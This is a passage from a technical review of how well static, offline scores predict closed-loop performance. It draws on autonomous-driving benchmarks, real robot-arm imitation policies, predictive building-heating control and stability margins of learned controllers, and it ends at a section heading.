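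Guo and colleagues also list results for AD-MLP, a planner that ignores the road, on a CARLA benchmark called Bench2Drive. It completed none of the routes successfully. Its displacement error on recorded drives, measured as average distance from the expert's path, was also the highest, at 3.64 against 0.62 to 1.96 for the other planners. Displacement error can detect a planner of this kind if the recorded drives contain enough turns and hazards.

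### Traffic that replays a recording

In non-reactive replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If a planner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and may run into it. If a planner cuts in sharply on another car, that car's driver doesn't brake or swerve, so the simulation misses any crash that braking or swerving would cause. Replay takes little compute and uses real traffic, but it becomes less realistic as the tested car moves away from the original driver's path.

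nuPlan allows a direct comparison with reactive traffic, in which the other vehicles follow IDM. The scores of the planners in the table change by at most four points between the two. The recorded human path drops from 94 to 80, because the other cars no longer do what the human was responding to and the fixed path can't adapt. For these planners, closing the loop around the planner mattered much more than making the traffic react. IDM vehicles only follow lanes and keep their distance, though, so this says little about drivers who negotiate a merge or make mistakes.

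NAVSIM, a later benchmark, combines replayed traffic with a static test. The planner sees one recorded moment and outputs a single path. A simulated controller follows that path for four seconds among replayed traffic, but the planner never sees the result or gets to correct it. The loop therefore closes around the path-following controller, while the planner itself stays outside it. NAVSIM calculates its score, called PDMS, as

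PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is 0 if the car comes within one second of a collision at its current speed and heading, and C is 0 if the car accelerates or turns too abruptly. EP is the car's progress along the route as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. A path with no faults and 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. A car that stays parked while the road ahead is clear scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it has no other faults.

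*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that this score agreed better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's static score did, in both rank and linear correlation. Switching the closed-loop test to reactive IDM traffic changed the agreement little. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a second version of the benchmark that adds scenes in which the car starts shifted or rotated from its recorded position. Like Codevilla's side cameras, these scenes test the planner in states that the human driver did not reach.

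Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, recommend separating static, non-reactive and reactive results and comparing planners only under the same protocol. The nuPlan table shows why, as the planner with the highest static score has one of the lowest closed-loop scores.

### NAVSIM scores against Bench2Drive results

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results to test whether NAVSIM's score predicts driving performance on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, with 44 kinds of hazard and traffic that reacts to the car being tested. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over all routes. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running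 a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 on that route.

They began with displacement error, the distance between the planned and expert paths. Across seven methods, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between displacement error and driving score, and describe the two as uncorrelated. The correlation has the desirable sign, but seven methods are far too few to show that it is zero. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.9 to +0.5, which includes both a strong useful relation and a moderate harmful one.

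The value is also doubtful. Calculated from the seven pairs that Wang and colleagues print, it is −0.14, but it becomes +0.37 without TCP, which has by far the largest displacement error and the lowest driving score. The 11 methods for which Guo and colleagues list both numbers give about −0.26, although three are versions of TCP. These samples are consistent with displacement error being a poor guide, but nuPlan and the CARLA experiments provide stronger evidence.

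NAVSIM's score did much better. Across eight methods, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002). The table lists them in order of their NAVSIM score and includes two of its components:

| Method | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
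| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The 95% interval for this correlation is also wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest methods, which rank last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the top five methods by NAVSIM score, the rank correlation is 0.60. The score is therefore less useful for choosing between competitive designs than the overall correlation of 0.90 suggests.

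Progress was the best single predictor of closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision component. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak collision result to a ceiling effect, as all eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5. Removing one method, SafeDrive, raises the collision correlation to about 0.67. Eight methods are too few to establish that progress predicts closed-loop driving better than collision avoidance does.

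SafeDrive has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight, but falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. In Wang and colleagues' data, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt make less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM but beat it on Bench2Drive, which casts doubt on their explanation that SafeDrive loses points for driving too cautiously and slowly. Slow driving should also lower these Bench2Drive scores only slightly, because the protocol behind them measures it separately as efficiency and relaxes the time limit. Chance may account for part of the drop, since one model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive is 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

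The two scores for a method may also come from different trained networks, because NAVSIM uses real camera images and Bench2Drive uses simulated ones. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained their planner on 103,000 real samples for NAVSIM and on 950 simulated clips for Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues tried to match model configurations but acknowledge that training data and other details may still differ. A correlation from such pairs shows that good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, but not that a static test of one network predicts how that network will drive.

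Both formulas also multiply a measure of progress by penalties for collisions and other faults. This is a reasonable design for a static score, but it makes some agreement between them likely, and that agreement does not establish whether either formula measures good driving on a road. Eight methods are also too few to show which formula is best. Wang and colleagues got the same 0.90 from NC × DAC × EP, DAC × EP and even DAC + EP.

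### Longer routes and small real vehicles

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, returned to Codevilla's question with harder tests. They made 82 versions of TransFuser, a planner that learns from camera and lidar data, by varying its inputs, image network and training time, and by randomly switching off parts of the network during testing (dropout). The versions drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Each version controlled both speed and steering, and infractions lowered its driving score.

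The measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues correlated less strongly with the driving score here. The correlation was 0.22 for the left, straight or right classification and 0.56 for the error relative to the correct angle. The distance between the final points of the planned and expert paths correlated more strongly than either. NAVSIM's score also correlated less strongly than it had on nuPlan.

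Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times on the same frame with dropout and calculating how much its outputs vary. A weighted sum of these errors had a correlation of 0.69, 0.08 above the best earlier measure. They optimised the weights, so part of the gain may come from fitting the weights to these models.

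Dropout also helped create the differences between the 82 versions, which could have favoured a measure based on dropout. Aich and colleagues provide some evidence against this. When they applied the uncertainty from a single network to every version, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. Estimating the uncertainty from several separately trained networks raised it to 0.80. The frames where networks are uncertain therefore seem to contain useful information about where driving goes wrong, whichever version is under test.

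They then tested smaller networks on real vehicles. In short indoor scenarios, a small robot car faced traffic lights and toys that crossed its path. The uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with every driving measure. On longer outdoor routes, a radio-controlled car drove over uneven ground with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. There the weighted error best predicted the success rate, but the plain error in steering and throttle better predicted the driving score. The advantage of uncertainty weighting is thus less certain outside simulation, and neither test comes close to driving a full-sized car in traffic.

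### Twenty checkpoints of one planner

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched networks by testing saved copies of their own planner, iPad. They took 20 random checkpoints from each of two versions of the planner, all saved after the tenth of 20 passes through the training data, when the planner had stabilised. They scored each checkpoint on recorded Bench2Drive data and in the closed loop.

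The overall static score and its progress component correlated positively with closed-loop performance. The collision and time-to-collision components correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer in replay tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that non-reactive replay may be responsible. Comfort also correlated negatively, probably because many Bench2Drive hazards call for sudden braking. Displacement error correlated negatively too, meaning that checkpoints closer to the expert's path tended to drive better.

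This is weak evidence that static collision scores are misleading. Guo and colleagues report no significance tests, and late checkpoints of one planner are likely to differ little, so random variation between simulations could easily change their ranking. The results still show a practical risk, because developers often use a static score to choose which checkpoint to keep. They suggest that choosing this way could be worse than choosing at random if safety in replay were the only criterion.

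### Scaling up a single family of models

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, report a much closer relation. Working at Waymo, they trained a family of models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model represents the movements of up to eight road users as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model represents text. Its training loss measures how much probability it gives to the recorded movements. The loss fell as a power law in the computing power used for training, and results in closed-loop simulation improved too. Wang and colleagues give the fitted curve for closed-loop failures as

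η(C) = aC^b + K

where C is the training compute, b is negative and K is the failure rate that more compute can't remove.

The static loss and the failure rate are linked through compute. Suppose the loss L approaches a floor L₀ in proportion to C^(−α), and the failure rate approaches K in proportion to C^(−β). Eliminating C gives

η − K ∝ (L − L₀)^(β/α)

Within the family, lower loss then goes with fewer failures at every scale. Another family can have a different failure rate at the same loss.

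The example plant shows how both patterns can occur together. The static score correctly ranks gains of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.6, whose loops multiply deviations by 1.05, 0.8 and 0.6. These gains all err in the same direction, since they are weaker than the reference gain of 0.7. The ranking fails when it includes a gain that errs in the other direction. A gain of 1.25 ties with 0.15 on error but settles fastest of all.

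A shared architecture is not enough to make errors on recorded data a reliable predictor of driving performance in simulation. Codevilla's networks all had the same basic design, and Aich's were all versions of TransFuser, but both groups found weak correlations for common error measures. They changed the cameras, loss functions or image networks, which can change the kind of mistake a model makes. The Waymo study mainly changed the amount of data, the model size and the compute. Its range of scales also produced large differences in quality, which are easier to detect than the small differences between iPad's late checkpoints.

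Studies that increase only the amount of training data disagree on whether closed-loop performance improves along with static error. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that static error followed a power law, with a correlation of −0.963 on logarithmic scales, but that closed-loop performance in a visual simulator did not improve in the same way. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which trained planners by behaviour cloning, fitted power laws to both the static losses and the closed-loop goal and collision rates, with high correlations in most cases. The results for reversing were much noisier because the data contained few examples of it. A team that wants to predict failures from the loss would have to measure both the loss and the failures at several scales of its own model family, and repeat the closed-loop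 tests whenever it changes the inputs, the loss function or the path-following controller.

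## Robot arms and building controllers scored both ways

Most of the driving studies ran their closed-loop tests in a simulator, where a rollout takes only computing time. On a real robot arm, someone has to watch every attempt and put the objects back, so developers have a stronger reason to rely on recorded demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured how well the error on such demonstrations predicts success on a physical arm.

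The arm was an SO-101, whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. It had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls on the table. An operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second arm that the first one copied. Cowling kept 25 for scoring and arranged the other 200 into nested training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200.

The study compared four types of policy, all of which output several actions at a time. ACT executes 100 actions before it uses the cameras again, SmolVLA and π0.5 execute 50, and Diffusion Policy executes 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 also take a written instruction and had learned from recordings of other robots before training on this task.

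The static score, which Cowling calls action error, is the average absolute difference between the policy's joint positions and the operator's over the actions the robot would execute. Its units are degrees for the five arm joints and points on a scale of 0 to 100 for the gripper. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints and compared these scores with 930 rollouts on the arm. Most checkpoints had ten rollouts, one from each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

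### Error and the number of demonstrations

More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate for every policy. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. The error therefore correlates with success, but so would any quantity that changes with the size of the training set.

To test whether the error added anything, Cowling simulated the rollouts 5,000 times, giving every checkpoint of a policy the average success rate for its number of demonstrations. In these simulations the error can't contain information about which checkpoint is better beyond the amount of data. Cowling also calculated the correlation among checkpoints that had trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds:

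| Policy | Checkpoints | Correlation of error with success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed data | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original data | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

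The observed correlations nearly match the expected ones, and none in the last column is statistically significant. The number of demonstrations each checkpoint used would have predicted its success about as well as its measured error did.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten rollouts give only a rough success rate. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), the companion study that produced the rollouts, found that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. ACT's seeds differed by no more than chance would explain, so there was little for the error to predict. SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than that. At 200 demonstrations, its four seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their errors were within about 1% of each other.

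Other static scores were worse guides. Networks trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest training loss, because a small set is easy to memorise, but they succeeded least often. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, even the loss on held-out demonstrations was misleading. This loss measures the network's error in removing random noise added to a demonstration, averaged over all noise levels. It rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the networks' output actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through.

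### The arm that never moves

In comparisons between policies, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. Cowling ranked five entries at 200 demonstrations, counting Diffusion Policy twice because it had trained on two versions of the recordings, and found a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The Diffusion Policy entry trained on the original recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

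With only five entries, random rankings would give a correlation this strong in either direction about 8% of the time. The scoring also favours Diffusion Policy, because errors grow with distance into the future and its error covers only 0.8 seconds of movement, compared with 3.3 seconds for ACT. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same horizon. At 200 demonstrations their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

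Almost all of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position, which Cowling calls initiation failure. This happened in 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings and 47% of SmolVLA's, but in none of ACT's or π0.5's. When SmolVLA's arm did move, it succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as π0.5.

Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure because the operator always moved eventually. The recordings begin with a pause before the operator's first movement, with a median length of 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames. After 60 frames of a median pause, the arm stays still for the next 24 steps, which is how many Diffusion Policy executes before it takes a new observation. Holding still is correct there, so a network can get a low error for the same behavior that causes the failure. The operator in the recording moves a moment later, and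 the next frames show the arm on its way to the ball. But in a rollout the arm stays where it is, the camera images don't change, and the network is likely to hold still again.

Executing a longer sequence of actions may help a robot start moving. ACT executes 3.3 seconds of actions at a time, so a sequence that starts during a typical pause should include the first movement. But π0.5 executes only half as much at a time and always started moving, so sequence length can't be the whole explanation.

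Cowling tested the effect of the pause by cutting it from the training recordings. Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70 in matched comparisons, while its error on similarly trimmed held-out recordings looked slightly worse. Lighting also contributed, because the room was dimmer during the rollouts than during the demonstrations. Under brighter light, the policy trained on untrimmed recordings started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Held-out recordings made under the training conditions would not reveal this effect either.

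SmolVLA's error correlated at −0.81 with success once the arm had started, and at −0.18 with how often the arm started. This suggests that the error measures how well the policy reaches and grasps. However, Cowling controlled for the number of demonstrations only when analysing overall success, and the error follows that number so closely that the −0.81 may partly reflect it.

All of these results come from a single author testing one task on one arm in one laboratory. Cowling tested only the final checkpoint of each training run on the arm, so the recommendation to use action error to decide when to stop training is based only on the errors, not on how earlier checkpoints performed. There is reason for caution because, as Cowling reports, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in an earlier study, robomimic, could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

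### Scoring the moments that decide the task

Averaging the error over a whole demonstration may hide the errors that matter. A gripper can carry a bottle along many paths, but every departure from the operator's path adds to the error. The grasp takes much less time and allows much less variation. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores only the parts of a demonstration where accuracy determines the outcome.

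An AI model that interprets video marks these parts in each held-out demonstration. It is instructed to start an interval about 5 cm before contact with an object or 10 cm from a target, and to leave out long movements through free space. Huang and colleagues then average the policy's overlapping predictions as the robot would during a rollout. They allow small timing differences between the predicted and recorded movements, so a correct grasp one step late adds little to the error. The score is the median squared error over the marked frames.

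The simulation tests covered 27 checkpoints, each with 20 attempts at 12 tasks. The critical-interval error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the plain squared error. Most of the improvement came from selecting the intervals, which on its own brought the correlation to −0.78. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest plain error would have meant using one trained on only 20% of the data, which succeeded in 10.8% of attempts, while the checkpoint with the lowest critical-interval error had the highest success rate, 53.3%.

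Huang and colleagues print the results for every checkpoint, so this advantage can be tested using Cowling's control for the amount of training data. Five of the 27 checkpoints differ in how much data they used. Among those five, plain error correlated with success at +0.90, which is the wrong direction, because it rose with more data. The critical-interval error correlated with success at −0.70, but the amount of data alone had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.80.

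Without those five checkpoints, the correlation is about −0.88 for critical-interval error and −0.77 for plain error. Critical-interval error therefore reflects more than the amount of data, but its lead over plain error falls from 0.26 to 0.11. This is also an easier test than Cowling's comparison of seeds, because the remaining 22 checkpoints differ in design, size or length of training, and their success rates range from 3% to 53%.

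The evidence from a real arm is less clear. For each of four tasks, Huang and colleagues compared four diffusion policies trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of object and environment. They tested each set of policies with new objects and in new environments, giving eight rankings. According to their printed results, critical-interval error ranked the policies better than the number of combinations did in three cases, worse in three and equally well in two. All three worse results came from tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues warn that differences in demonstration style can distort the error. With only four policies in each ranking, even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in 24.

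This measure would probably also miss initiation failure, because the marked intervals begin when the gripper is already near an object or target. Cowling suggests testing for it directly by giving each policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second.

### Good predictions and bad plans

When a network only predicts how the plant will behave and a planner chooses the actions, as in model predictive control, accurate predictions on recorded data don't guarantee good plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch". Training maximises the likelihood the model assigns to recorded next states, and the planner maximises reward, but neither step includes a check that better predictions lead to more reward.

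Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of the cartpole task and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they calculated the likelihood on data from successful runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with wide scatter. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

They also altered a cartpole model to make its plans worse without making its predictions worse. Using a search method that adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, they reduced the reward from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions stayed much the same except for one brief change. The result shows that a model can score well on likelihood and still plan poorly, but because the model was altered deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

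As a partial remedy, they gave more weight in training to states near the best known trajectory. This helped when data were scarce. But when all the training data lay too close to that trajectory, the planner did worse, because the model was not robust to small departures from it. The method also needs a good trajectory in advance, which is often what the developer is trying to find.

The running example shows how narrow data can mislead a planner. Suppose a developer records the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) while the reference controller, u = −0.7x, is running. The developer then fits a model of the form

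x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t)

Because u is always −0.7x in the recordings, the model predicts ax − 0.7bx, and every pair (a, b) with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits equally well. The true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0. In the second model, deviations halve at each step whatever the control action. A planner that uses this model and penalizes control effort will apply no control, and the real state will grow by 20% per step.

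Engineers could distinguish the two models by adding random pushes to the controller's actions, a technique called excitation, because the second model would fail to predict the effect of each push. Collecting more recordings of the same kind would not distinguish them.

### Heating plans for simulated houses

Building records have a similar weakness, since a thermostat keeps the temperature near its set-point and heats mainly when the house is cold. A predictive controller needs to know what happens when the heating does something else. In two studies of simulated houses, the controller predicts the indoor temperature from the weather and a proposed heating schedule. It searches for the schedule that minimises

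Σ [w₀ε² + w₁u² + w₂(u − u_previous)²]

Here ε is how far the temperature is outside the comfort band, in kelvins (K, the same size as degrees Celsius), and u is the heating power as a fraction of its maximum. The last term discourages abrupt changes. The comfort band is 20–21 °C at night and on weekends, and 17–24 °C during the day on weekdays.

Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, compared two kinds of thermal model on eight simulated houses. An RC model treats the house like an electrical circuit, with resistances for its insulation and capacities for the heat it stores. Only a few numbers have to come from the data, and the researchers estimated them in three ways. The alternative was a neural network that predicted temperatures without any built-in physics. A conventional PI controller, which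 reacts to the current and accumulated temperature error without making predictions, served as a baseline:

| Controller's model | Prediction error over 24 hours (K) | Average control cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.32 | 5,503 |
| RC, estimated by a network pretrained on other houses | 0.92 | 177 |
| RC, estimated by a network trained from scratch | 1.13 | 201 |
| RC, estimated by a genetic algorithm | 1.36 | 203 |
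| None (PI controller) | – | 265 |

The prediction errors are root-mean-square values after training on 12 days of data. For the control test, each method used the amount of data that had given its best predictions. The cost has no physical unit. Its weights make one quarter-hour at 1 K outside the comfort band count as much as 100 quarter-hours of heating at full power.

The neural network produced the worst plans even though its predictions were by far the best. Its cost was higher than the PI controller's in all eight houses, and even in its best house it was 999, compared with 147 for the pretrained RC model. Raisch and colleagues attribute this to poor predictions in conditions outside the training data. The RC model's physics limits its errors there, because more heating always raises the temperature it predicts.

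The neural network also needed a different optimisation method, which could have found worse schedules. A second study of 32 simulated houses makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, used the same kind of optimisation with neural networks but varied the networks' training data. One set came from 64 houses under ordinary thermostat-style control. Others came from the same houses with heating patterns that ignored the temperature, such as ramps between zero and full power.

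The researchers measured each network's error one hour ahead on two kinds of test data, one from ordinary operation and the other from houses under predictive control. The table includes a linear model that learned from each house's own recent data and was retrained daily:

| Training data | Model | Error in ordinary operation (K) | Error under predictive control (K) | Average control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
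| Ordinary operation | MLP | 0.069 | 3.564 | 81,198 |
| Ordinary operation | LSTM | 0.075 | 1.144 | 4,597 |
| Ordinary operation | Transformer | 0.033 | 1.313 | 15,703 |
| Ramped heating | MLP | 0.273 | 0.257 | 607 |
| Ramped heating | LSTM | 0.242 | 0.252 | 610 |
| Ramped heating | Transformer | 0.140 | 0.140 | 637 |
| The house's own data | Linear | 0.10 | 0.66 | 649 |
| None | PI controller | – | – | 964 |

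An MLP is a simple feed-forward network, while LSTMs and transformers are designed for sequences. These costs aren't comparable with those of the eight-house study, because here being 1 K outside the band for a quarter-hour counts the same as heating at full power for a quarter-hour. Discomfort accounts for 80,915 of the MLP's cost of 81,198, which is equivalent to a root-mean-square departure of about 5.2 K from the comfort band over the 2,976 quarter-hours of a 31-day month. By the same calculation, the MLP trained on ramped heating was about 0.1 K outside the band. The first MLP also used only about half as much heating, which suggests that it left the houses cold.

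On ordinary data, the transformer trained on ordinary operation had the lowest error, at 0.033 K, but its control cost was about 25 times that of the transformer trained on ramps. The error under predictive control was a much better guide to control cost, since the two rose roughly together. Measuring that error requires running predictive control on the building, so it is not a static score. The same is true of the error on a network's own states in imitation learning.

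Even this second error was useful mainly for detecting bad models, because once the predictions were good enough, further accuracy didn't produce better control. Nine of the networks had trained on some form of excited data, and their average costs were all between 607 and 737. Across those nine, the rank correlation between error under predictive control and cost, calculated from the printed averages, was only about −0.1.

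The training and test houses came from the same simulator, and each had a single heated zone. The controllers also received perfect weather forecasts, so the low costs of the ramp-trained networks may not carry over to real buildings. Raisch and colleagues use simulated houses for excitation partly because exciting occupied houses would make them uncomfortable to live in.

Bünning, Huber and colleagues (2021) had more encouraging results in earlier experiments in an occupied Swiss apartment, reported in *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*. They tested a linear model, a random forest and a neural network in predictive control. The linear model had clearly lower prediction errors, but all three kept the apartment comfortable, and predictive control saved 26% to 49% of heating and cooling energy compared with the existing on-off controller. Bünning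 and colleagues conclude that any reasonably predictive model is good enough. However, their machine-learning models were more constrained than the networks in the simulated houses. The random forest, for example, used a linear formula for the effect of the control action, which may have prevented the worst errors.

Whether a model predicts well enough for control also depends on how strongly the controller reacts to its predictions. In the 32-house study, Raisch and colleagues raised the weight on comfort from 1 to 10 without changing the penalty on abrupt heating changes. With the linear model, the upper-quartile cost across houses rose from 764 to 830,441. If the controller had behaved as before, the higher weight could have raised it to at most about 7,600. With the MLP trained on ramps, it rose only from 713 to 940. Raisch and colleagues explain that the higher weight allows larger changes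 in heating from one step to the next, which can turn the linear model's prediction errors into oscillations.

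## Stability margins of learned controllers

In the 32-house study, one controller oscillated after Raisch and colleagues raised the weight on comfort, and nothing in the control costs had indicated that it would. Engineers can detect such a risk before anything changes by calculating the loop's stability margin, which measures how much change the loop tolerates.

### Gain, phase and delay

A stable loop reaches the edge of instability when some change makes the loop transfer function L equal to −1 at some frequency.

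*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the gain margin as the range of factors that can multiply L while the loop stays stable. In the running example with u = −kx, the loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2, so the gain margin is 0.2/k to 2.2/k. That is 0.29 to 3.14 for the reference gain of 0.7 and 0.16 to 1.76 for the learned gain of 1.25. The learned gain of 0.15 has the same static score as 1.25 but no margin, because its loop is unstable.

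The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop tolerates when its gain stays the same. Lag alone can make L equal to −1 only at a frequency ω where the size of L is already 1. If the angle of L there is between −180° and 0°, the margin is

φ = 180° + angle of L(ω)

When the size of L is 1 at several frequencies, the smallest margin counts.

A time delay also causes lag, and the lag grows with frequency. A delay of T seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by ωT radians, so

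delay margin = φ/ω

with φ in radians. For example, a phase margin of 20 degrees is 0.349 radians. At 10 radians per second this allows a delay of 0.035 seconds, or 35 milliseconds. At 100 radians per second, the same 20 degrees allows only 3.5 milliseconds, and the network's computing time has to fit within that along with any delay in the sensors and actuators.

### Changes in gain and phase together

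Real plants usually differ from their models in gain and phase at once. A single complex number f can represent both changes, with its size as the gain factor and its angle as the phase shift. The symmetric disk margin considers all the changes

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α

where δ is also complex. When δ is 0, f is 1 and the loop is unchanged. The disk margin is the largest α for which every such f leaves the loop stable, and the formula of Seiler and colleagues for it reduces to

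α = smallest value, over all frequencies, of 2|1 + L|/|1 − L|

A disk margin of α guarantees that the closed loop stays stable if the gain alone rises or falls by a factor of up to (2 + α)/(2 − α), or if the phase alone shifts by up to 2 arctan(α/2).

For the running example, L is k/(z − 1.2), where z stands for a shift of one time step. The formulas give:

| | Reference gain 0.7 | Learned gain 1.25 |
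|---|---|---|
| Gain factors tolerated | 0.29 to 3.14 | 0.16 to 1.76 |
| Phase margin | 56° | 48° |
| Delay margin | 1.6 steps | 0.7 steps |
| Disk margin α | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| Gain factors the disk guarantees | 0.32 to 3.14 | 0.57 to 1.76 |
| Phase shift the disk guarantees | 55° | 31° |

The delay margins agree with the first section, where the reference loop settled when the measurement was one step late but not when it was two steps late. With the gain of 1.25, the loop can't tolerate even one step of delay.

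The disk's guarantees for single changes can be much lower than the actual margins, as the second column shows, but they also cover combinations. Seiler and colleagues calculate the margins of the loop

L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10)

which tolerates a gain increase of 3.6 times or a phase lag of 29 degrees. However, an increase of only 23% combined with a lag of 23 degrees makes it unstable. They warn that this matters more when a computer designs the controller. Older hand-designed controllers had too few adjustable parts to reach large gain and phase margins while remaining fragile to combined changes, but an optimiser with a rich class of controllers can do so. A neural network is such a class.

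A controller with several outputs can tolerate large gain changes in any one of them but become unstable when several change slightly at once. Seiler and colleagues show this with a simplified spinning satellite that has two control inputs. The loop stays stable if either input's gain alone is multiplied by any positive factor, but it becomes unstable if one gain falls by 10% while the other rises by 10%. A disk margin that lets both inputs change independently accounts for such combinations, and it guarantees stability only for gain changes of about 10%. Testing a robot's motors one at a time could miss the same kind of weakness.

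### Near-optimal cost with almost no margin

In 1978, John Doyle showed that an optimal controller can have an arbitrarily small stability margin. His example is a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the objective is a weighted sum of squared states and actions. The optimal controller estimates the state from noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. An optimal controller that can measure every state exactly has provably good margins, but Doyle's example shows that this guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state.

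Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Doyle's plant with time steps of 0.1 seconds. The plant has two states and is unstable without control, and the controller receives a noisy measurement of only the first state. The LQG controller has the lowest possible average cost, 137,300, but its loop is stable only for gain factors between 0.9802 and 1.0007. An actuator 0.1% stronger than the model predicts would therefore make the loop unstable. The phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

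They then trained a controller with four adjustable parameters to maximise a reward equal to the negative of the same cost. They started from 30,000 random points and improved each by gradient steps. The best controller had a cost 8.3% above the optimum. Its phase margin was 0.33 degrees, and it tolerated gain factors from 0.9633 to 1.0109, so a gain increase of just over 1% would still destabilise it.

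Venkataraman and Seiler found that a controller that did well on their reward had poor stability margins. They calculated the reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from rollouts, so too little data can't explain the result. The margins were poor because the reward didn't include any change in the plant.

Doyle's plant is a deliberately difficult example, but the same problem appeared in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which has a slow rigid motion and a faster vibration. In 25 training runs, the costs were between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. Despite these similar costs, the gain increase that the disk margin guaranteed each controller could tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%, a more than twentyfold difference.

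### Perturbing the input during training

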